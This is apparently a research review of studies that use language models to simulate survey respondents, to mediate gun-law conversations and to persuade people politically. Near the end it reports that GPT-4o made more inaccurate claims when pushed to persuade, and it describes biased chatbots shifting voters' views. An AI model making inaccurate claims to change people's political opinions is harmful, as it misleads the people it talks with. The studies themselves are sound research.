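Models have improved a great deal since ChatGPT 3.5, so its failures might no longer matter. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, tested this with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026. They simulated each of 2,012 Singaporean participants in the World Values Survey 30 times, on 27 questions about immigration and ethics. They did this with a few questions at a time, and again with the whole questionnaire in a single prompt. The single prompt was much faster and generally no less accurate.

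The simulated averages were off by about 0.4 standard deviations, which is moderately good, but the spread was far worse. The simulated answers had only 23% or 24% of the human standard deviation, and on eight questions every simulated person gave the same answer. For example, none said that taking a bribe could ever be justified, though some real Singaporeans did. Answers about homosexuality were the main exception, with about 70% of the human spread.

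Simulated respondents also reproduced the relationships between answers poorly. Lam and colleagues measured how strongly each pair of simulated answers was related, then compared the pattern across pairs with the human one. The two patterns correlated at 0.28 to 0.42 for immigration and 0.57 to 0.69 for ethics, while resampling the real respondents gave a correlation of almost exactly 1.

The comparison with the BYU group's early results is not quite fair, because these personas included 14 facts about each person but not party or ideology. Singapore probably also appears less in the training data than the United States. Missing facts could easily explain why a model gets individuals wrong, but not why its answers vary so little, because a faithful simulation given less information about someone would vary its answers more.

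A likelier explanation is that the model tends to give the most probable answer, as GPT-3 did at a low temperature. Suppose again that 60 of 100 people vote Republican, but this time all 100 have the same backstory. A faithful simulation would match about 52 of the 100 votes, as before. A model that always answered "Republican" would match 60, but its results would include no votes for anyone else. A model can therefore predict individual votes more accurately while representing the group less accurately.

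*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports evidence for this explanation. Asking an aligned model directly what percentage of people would give each answer cut the error by more than half, compared with simulating people one by one and counting their answers. The model apparently contained much of the right information, but the usual method of silicon sampling did not extract it. Researchers who only want the percentages may do better without simulating individuals.

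Other research from 2026 supports the BYU group's claim that alignment is part of the cause. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) followed a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 through its training. The base model's answers varied too much, 1.22 times as much as human answers. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow instructions, cut that figure by 0.63, to about 0.6, and raised accuracy by less than one percentage point. Learning from human preferences then restored a little of the variety, so developers could not avoid the loss just by leaving out that later stage.

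Ku (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, gave three open models some of a person's answers to surveys in Taiwan and had them predict others. The models were right 52% of the time, within 6 percentage points of a conventional statistical model trained on data from the same population. Their accuracy ranged from 67% on partisan attitudes to 23% on questions about Taiwan's sovereignty. The conventional model's answers also varied too little, although it had no alignment training, and the effects of alignment differed greatly between families of language models. This fits the group's advice to test each model separately, but it also means that switching to a base model will not reliably solve the problem.

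The economist Steve Bickley describes a study in *Nature*, led by the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar, in which models such as GPT-4 predicted the results of many social science experiments surprisingly well. Lyman and colleagues cite an early version that covered 476 experimental treatments and found a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and real results. A model can predict experiments well even if it does poorly on surveys, because an experiment's effect is a difference between two averages. If the model makes every simulated respondent 10 points too friendly in both conditions, the error cancels out.

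If the model were wrong about how people respond to the treatment itself, that error would not cancel out. A high correlation across hundreds of treatments also does not show which individual predictions are wrong. In *Experimental and Observational Inferences from LLMs*, a project still in progress, Busby's lab is replicating a published political science article to find out when simulated people give correct estimates of cause and effect.

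## AI help in political conversation and persuasion, 2023 to 2026

Busby and his colleagues have also used language models to help people talk to each other. Real people give all the answers in this work, so the group does not have to show that a model can imitate them. In October 2022 they brought together Americans who disagreed about gun laws and gave some of them an AI assistant that suggested more considerate ways to phrase their messages. Christopher Bail, who studies sociology and public policy at Duke University, worked with the BYU researchers on the experiment.

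### Rewording messages about gun laws

In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023), 1,574 people first said whether gun laws should be stricter, were about right or should be less strict. The researchers then paired people who wanted stricter laws with people who had given either of the other answers. Every pair disagreed, but some were further apart than others, because people who thought the current laws were about right counted as opponents of stricter laws.

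The pairs exchanged text messages on a platform that the group had built. In a randomly chosen set of conversations, one partner (never both) had an assistant that ran on GPT-3. It stepped in the first time that person wrote a message of more than four words, and again at every other turn, however polite or rude the message was. Each time, it showed three alternatives in random order:

- **Restate:** repeat the other person's main point, to show that the writer has taken it in.
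- **Validate:** accept that people can legitimately hold a different view, without agreeing with it.
- **Be more polite:** make the same point in more courteous language.

The writer could send one of these three rewordings, edit it, or send the original. The assistant offered 2,742 rewordings and participants accepted 1,798, about two-thirds. Polite rewordings were slightly more popular than the other two kinds. BYU later reported by mistake that participants had accepted all 2,742. The acceptance rate is uncertain because the group also counted only 899 original messages replaced by a rewording, exactly half of 1,798, and did not explain the difference.

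Afterwards, participants rated the quality of the conversation, mainly whether they felt understood and respected. They also answered four questions about democratic reciprocity, which is the willingness to respect political opponents and accept that opponents' views deserve a hearing. These questions were about everyone who disagreed with them on guns, not just the person they talked to.

The assistant mostly benefited the partners of the people who used it. These partners rated the conversation 4 percentage points higher than people in conversations without the assistant, and their reciprocity was 2.5 points higher. The people who used the assistant did not rate the conversation any better, but their reciprocity rose about as much as their partners' did. Busby told Nautilus that both partners "felt like the experience was better", although in the published results only the partner without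 the assistant rated it higher.

Those figures come from conversations long enough for at least one suggestion, compared with equally long ones without the assistant. In conversations that reached all four suggestions, the partners' gain in reciprocity was about 6 points. The group concluded that more suggestions have a larger effect, but the evidence for this is weaker than for the basic result. Only 44% of participants were in full-length conversations, and the experiment did not assign conversation length. People willing to argue about guns with a stranger for that long may simply respond better to a considerate message.

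Opinions on gun laws moved slightly, and no more with the assistant than without it, as the group had predicted. "That was intentional," Busby told Nautilus. "We wanted this to be about improving people's experiences with disagreement."

The group contacted participants again nearly three months later and found no sign that the effects had lasted. The gain in conversation quality was also modest, although Busby told Nautilus that it was comparable to the effects in other conversation experiments. The main case for the assistant is therefore that it would be cheaper than human moderators, who need training and can handle only a few conversations at a time, while a program could work in millions. Because the participants had signed up for a survey, the experiment could not show whether people would leave such an assistant on during a real quarrel.

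### Politeness, understanding and control

The assistant may make people sound as if they understand each other when they do not. Argyle and colleagues knew that critics had warned against overvaluing civility, so they defined a good conversation as one in which people feel respected and understood. That is a better goal than good manners, but people can feel understood when they are not. When someone sends GPT-3's restatement of the other person's argument, it may show only that GPT-3 could summarize the argument. The group's main measures did not test whether either person could describe the other's view more accurately afterwards.

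Reciprocity also rose among the people who used the assistant, which is the best reply to this worry. They reported their own attitude to their opponents, so a partner's considerate wording cannot fully explain the results.

Later research suggests that tone is only part of what makes a political discussion go well. In *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025) used a language model to vary the tone of political messages, how well they justified their position and how much willingness to compromise they expressed. All three affected the quality of people's replies. Together they made a high-quality reply 1.6 to 2 times as likely and left people more open to other views, again without changing their political attitudes. The BYU assistant helped participants with tone and acknowledgement but left them to come up with better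 reasons themselves.

It is also unclear how much improving political conversations helps democracy. Santoro and Broockman (2022), in *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, found that a friendly conversation made people warmer towards the other party's voters, but not towards its politicians, and did not improve their attitudes on democratic accountability. The conversations were brief, so longer or repeated ones might do more.

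Another objection is that a company running such an assistant could use it to steer debate. Argyle and colleagues pointed out that participants could refuse every suggestion and that their opinions on gun laws did not shift. They also sorted the messages by topic and found no significant difference between the originals and the rewordings. That check is limited, because a rewording can keep a message's topic while removing its criticism. In an example from The Daily Universe, the assistant replaces "guns are a stain on democracy" with "I understand that you value guns", which removes the writer's argument if that is the whole message.

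The group's answers are reasonable for their own assistant, but they don't cover assistants built by others. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) describes a similar tool for group discussions, based on GPT-4o. In one version, the researchers had the model consider other group members' views. In the other, they instructed it to "reinforce the participant's stance (even if it is divisive)". Users would see much the same kind of suggestion box in both versions, but whether it calmed an argument or hardened it would depend on the instructions given to the model.

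Being on guard does not fully protect people either. GeekWire's *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection* describes research at the University of Washington in which politically biased chatbots moved both Democrats and Republicans. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT correct 2,144 Americans' misconceptions about economic policy. Warning participants that the model was biased against their party reduced its persuasive effect by only 28%. ChatGPT was right in that experiment, but such a warning may not work much better against a misleading chatbot.

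Busby described a related problem to The Daily Universe in October 2023. He said the group had worked hard to stop the assistant from changing anyone's political position, which meant that it did not correct misinformation either. It could therefore help someone put a false claim more politely. An assistant that corrected false claims would avoid this, but whoever ran it would have to decide what was true, and so would have much more power to steer the debate.

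### Tailored messages and conversations

The group had tried not to change people's opinions in the 2023 experiment, but they set out to do so in their next experiments. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues tested two common ideas about what makes a message persuasive. One is that a message works better if it is tailored to the recipient, which is why campaigns spend money on microtargeting. The other, from the elaboration likelihood model in psychology, is that people change their minds more, and for longer, when they think hard about an argument.

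Researchers had struggled to test these ideas separately. A human persuader who tailors a message also takes longer and brings their own personality, and either could affect the result. GPT-4 could write thousands of different messages at once in a similar style, so the group used it in place of trained assistants like those in Busby's early contact experiments.

They ran two preregistered experiments in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one with 1,819 on whether teachers should bring their social and political views into the classroom. After participants had given their opinion, GPT-4 argued for the opposite side in one of four ways:

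- a single generic message;
- a single message tailored to the person's age, religion, party and other traits;
- a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued its case directly;
- a six-turn "motivational interview", a counselling technique in which the interviewer draws out people's own reasons for changing.

Control groups read or chatted about board games. The researchers expected each of the four approaches to work better than the one before, with the generic message weakest and the motivational interview strongest.

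The results did not follow that order. Most of the approaches shifted opinions by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and the generic message did about as well as the tailored one and the direct conversation. The motivational interview was often the weakest, and it had no clear effect on immigration. Support for a political candidate who took GPT-4's side moved by similar amounts. The experiments were large enough to detect differences of more than about 1.5 points between approaches, so tailoring and conversation could have had a small advantage but probably not a big one.

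Because of a programming error, everyone who started out neutral on immigration received the pro-immigration argument instead of being randomly assigned a side. The group fixed the error for the education experiment, and separate results for people with different starting opinions suggest that the error did not matter much.

The effects on democratic reciprocity were weak and inconsistent. It rose clearly only after both kinds of conversation about education, perhaps because GPT-4 often argued for tolerance on that subject. On immigration, people moved closer to their opponents' position but did not come to respect them more. In 2023 the group had found more respect and no change of opinion. The two studies used different tasks and topics, so the comparison is imperfect, but together they support Busby's long-standing view that people can respect each other without agreeing. They are also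 evidence against the hope that better arguments alone would make partisans less hostile.

### Why a much larger trial disagreed

Two months after the group published its results, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) reported a much larger set of experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They found that talking with a model was more persuasive than reading a message written by the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. They noted that this contrasted sharply with the BYU study.

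| | Argyle and colleagues | Hackenburg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 3,681 in the United States | 76,977 in the United Kingdom |
| Issues | 2 | 707 |
| Models | GPT-4 | 19, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 |
| Length of conversation | 6 turns, a few minutes at most | 2 to 10 turns, 9 minutes on average |
| Gain from conversation over one message | None detected | 2.9 to 3.6 points |
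| Gain from tailoring | None detected | 0.4 points |

The findings on tailoring are broadly consistent. The gain of 0.4 points found in a sample of nearly 77,000 is real but far too small for the BYU experiments to detect. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) also found no significant advantage for tailored messages. These results are fairly strong evidence against the fear that AI will persuade people mainly by using their personal data, at least with the kinds of data researchers have tried.

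The disagreement about conversation is harder to explain, but it may be smaller than it looks. The BYU experiments could have detected a gain of 3 points, but all the effects were larger in the British experiments, including those of single messages. If a gain of 2.94 points made conversation 41% more persuasive, the single message must have moved opinions by about 7 points (2.94 ÷ 0.41), roughly twice as much as in the BYU study. If conversation increased the BYU effects of 2.5 to 4 points by the British percentages, the gain would be only about 1 to 2 points, which is close to the smallest difference the BYU experiments could detect.

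The smaller effects in the BYU study may be partly due to its topics. Many Americans have firm views on immigration, while Hackenburg and colleagues covered hundreds of issues, including some that people had probably never thought much about. The BYU participants all heard arguments against their own view, but this does not explain the difference, because in the British experiments people who disagreed at the start changed their views more than average.

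The studies also had the models argue in different ways. Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight strategies and found that giving people many facts and pieces of evidence worked best. This moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when using the evidence strategy. The BYU group had instructed GPT-4 to imitate the way ordinary citizens try to persuade each other. It had also tried to keep the content of the arguments similar in all four approaches, because it was testing whether interaction itself makes an argument more persuasive. If conversation works mostly because it leaves room for more information, the BYU design would have removed much of its advantage.

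This could also explain why the motivational interview did badly, since the group had told GPT-4 not to introduce new arguments in it. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise found that deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views at length, worked less well than a plain instruction to persuade.

The larger study is better evidence of what a chatbot can do when someone sets out to make it persuasive, and its results are more worrying than the BYU group's. The same version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when it concentrated on facts and evidence, compared with 78% otherwise. More than a third of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. By June 2026 researchers were comparing models with professional-level human opponents, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that the AI was more persuasive.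 But all of these results come from people who had agreed to take part in a study, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have a long, fact-filled political argument with a chatbot.

### The lab and its unpublished projects

The BYU group now works through SAIL, a lab Busby co-founded. SAIL says it studies the constructive roles AI can play in civic engagement and democratic participation, particularly whether AI can help people develop democratic skills. It does not name its other founders, but credits the founding team with the research on AI as a moderator of political discussion. Gubler, Wingate, Lyman and twelve other students are members. Argyle is also a member, although she is now an associate professor at Purdue University. BYU lists Busby as an assistant professor, and he has apparently not been promoted since he joined.

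One of the lab's projects tries to teach people to disagree well, so that they can do it without an assistant. Busby, Argyle, Gubler, Lyman, Wingate and Parker Davis, a political science student, wrote an unpublished paper on it, *Productive Disagreement as a Skill*, for the Midwest Political Science Association's 2026 conference. According to SAIL's *Artificial Intelligence and Improving Democratic Skills*, one AI agent coaches participants during the training, and a separate agent then plays an opponent in a potentially heated discussion. People can practise without risking a friendship, and the researchers can see whether they have improved.

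This is a sensible response to the 2023 results, where the effects disappeared within three months, because a skill might last longer than a suggestion on a screen. SAIL says in its summary that guided practice can build confidence and reduce conflict, but the lab has not published any data to support this. Building confidence is also easier than reducing conflict, and doing well against a simulated opponent does not guarantee doing well against an angry relative. The group's own research on alignment found that aligned models often avoided expressing dislike of social groups, so a simulated opponent may be too reasonable to provide good practice. The researchers plan to test whether the training carries over to conversations with other people.

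Others are working on the same idea. Braver Angels' *Depolarization Dōjō* lets people rehearse political disagreements with AI characters, and the MIT Center for Constructive Communication's *Squat Rack* uses AI voices to simulate difficult conversations.

SAIL also lists an unpublished study of voice and gender, which Jessica Preece of BYU has submitted to a political science conference. The researchers had 4,300 people talk by phone with AI agents that tried to change their minds on a political topic. The agents all had the same instructions, but each was randomly given a male- or female-sounding voice. SAIL's *The Sound of Persuasion* reports no overall difference in persuasiveness. However, female-sounding voices were less persuasive when they took positions that did not fit stereotypes about women, while male-sounding voices were no less persuasive when they went against stereotypes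 about men.

It is very hard to vary only the voice with human speakers, and in Busby's early experiment in Wilmette, accent was not the only difference. AI voices largely solve this problem, and the lab plans to use them to study race and accent as well, according to SAIL's *LLM Voice Pilot*. The finding on gender still needs a full publication, because the summary does not give the size of the penalty or list the positions that counted as going against stereotypes.

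Busby's warnings about using AI to study public opinion have become more explicit and much stronger since 2023. In July 2026 he and several co-authors, including Joshua Clinton, who had criticized silicon sampling two years earlier, posted a new version of their preprint *Public Opinion in the Age of AI* (Clinton, Barari, Busby et al., 2026). They write that AI tools are faster, cheaper and more flexible than anything researchers had before, but can blur the line between measuring opinion and manufacturing it. They warn that replacing human answers entirely with AI ones could lead to "a form of epistemic collapse", in which public opinion research would lose its connection to the public.
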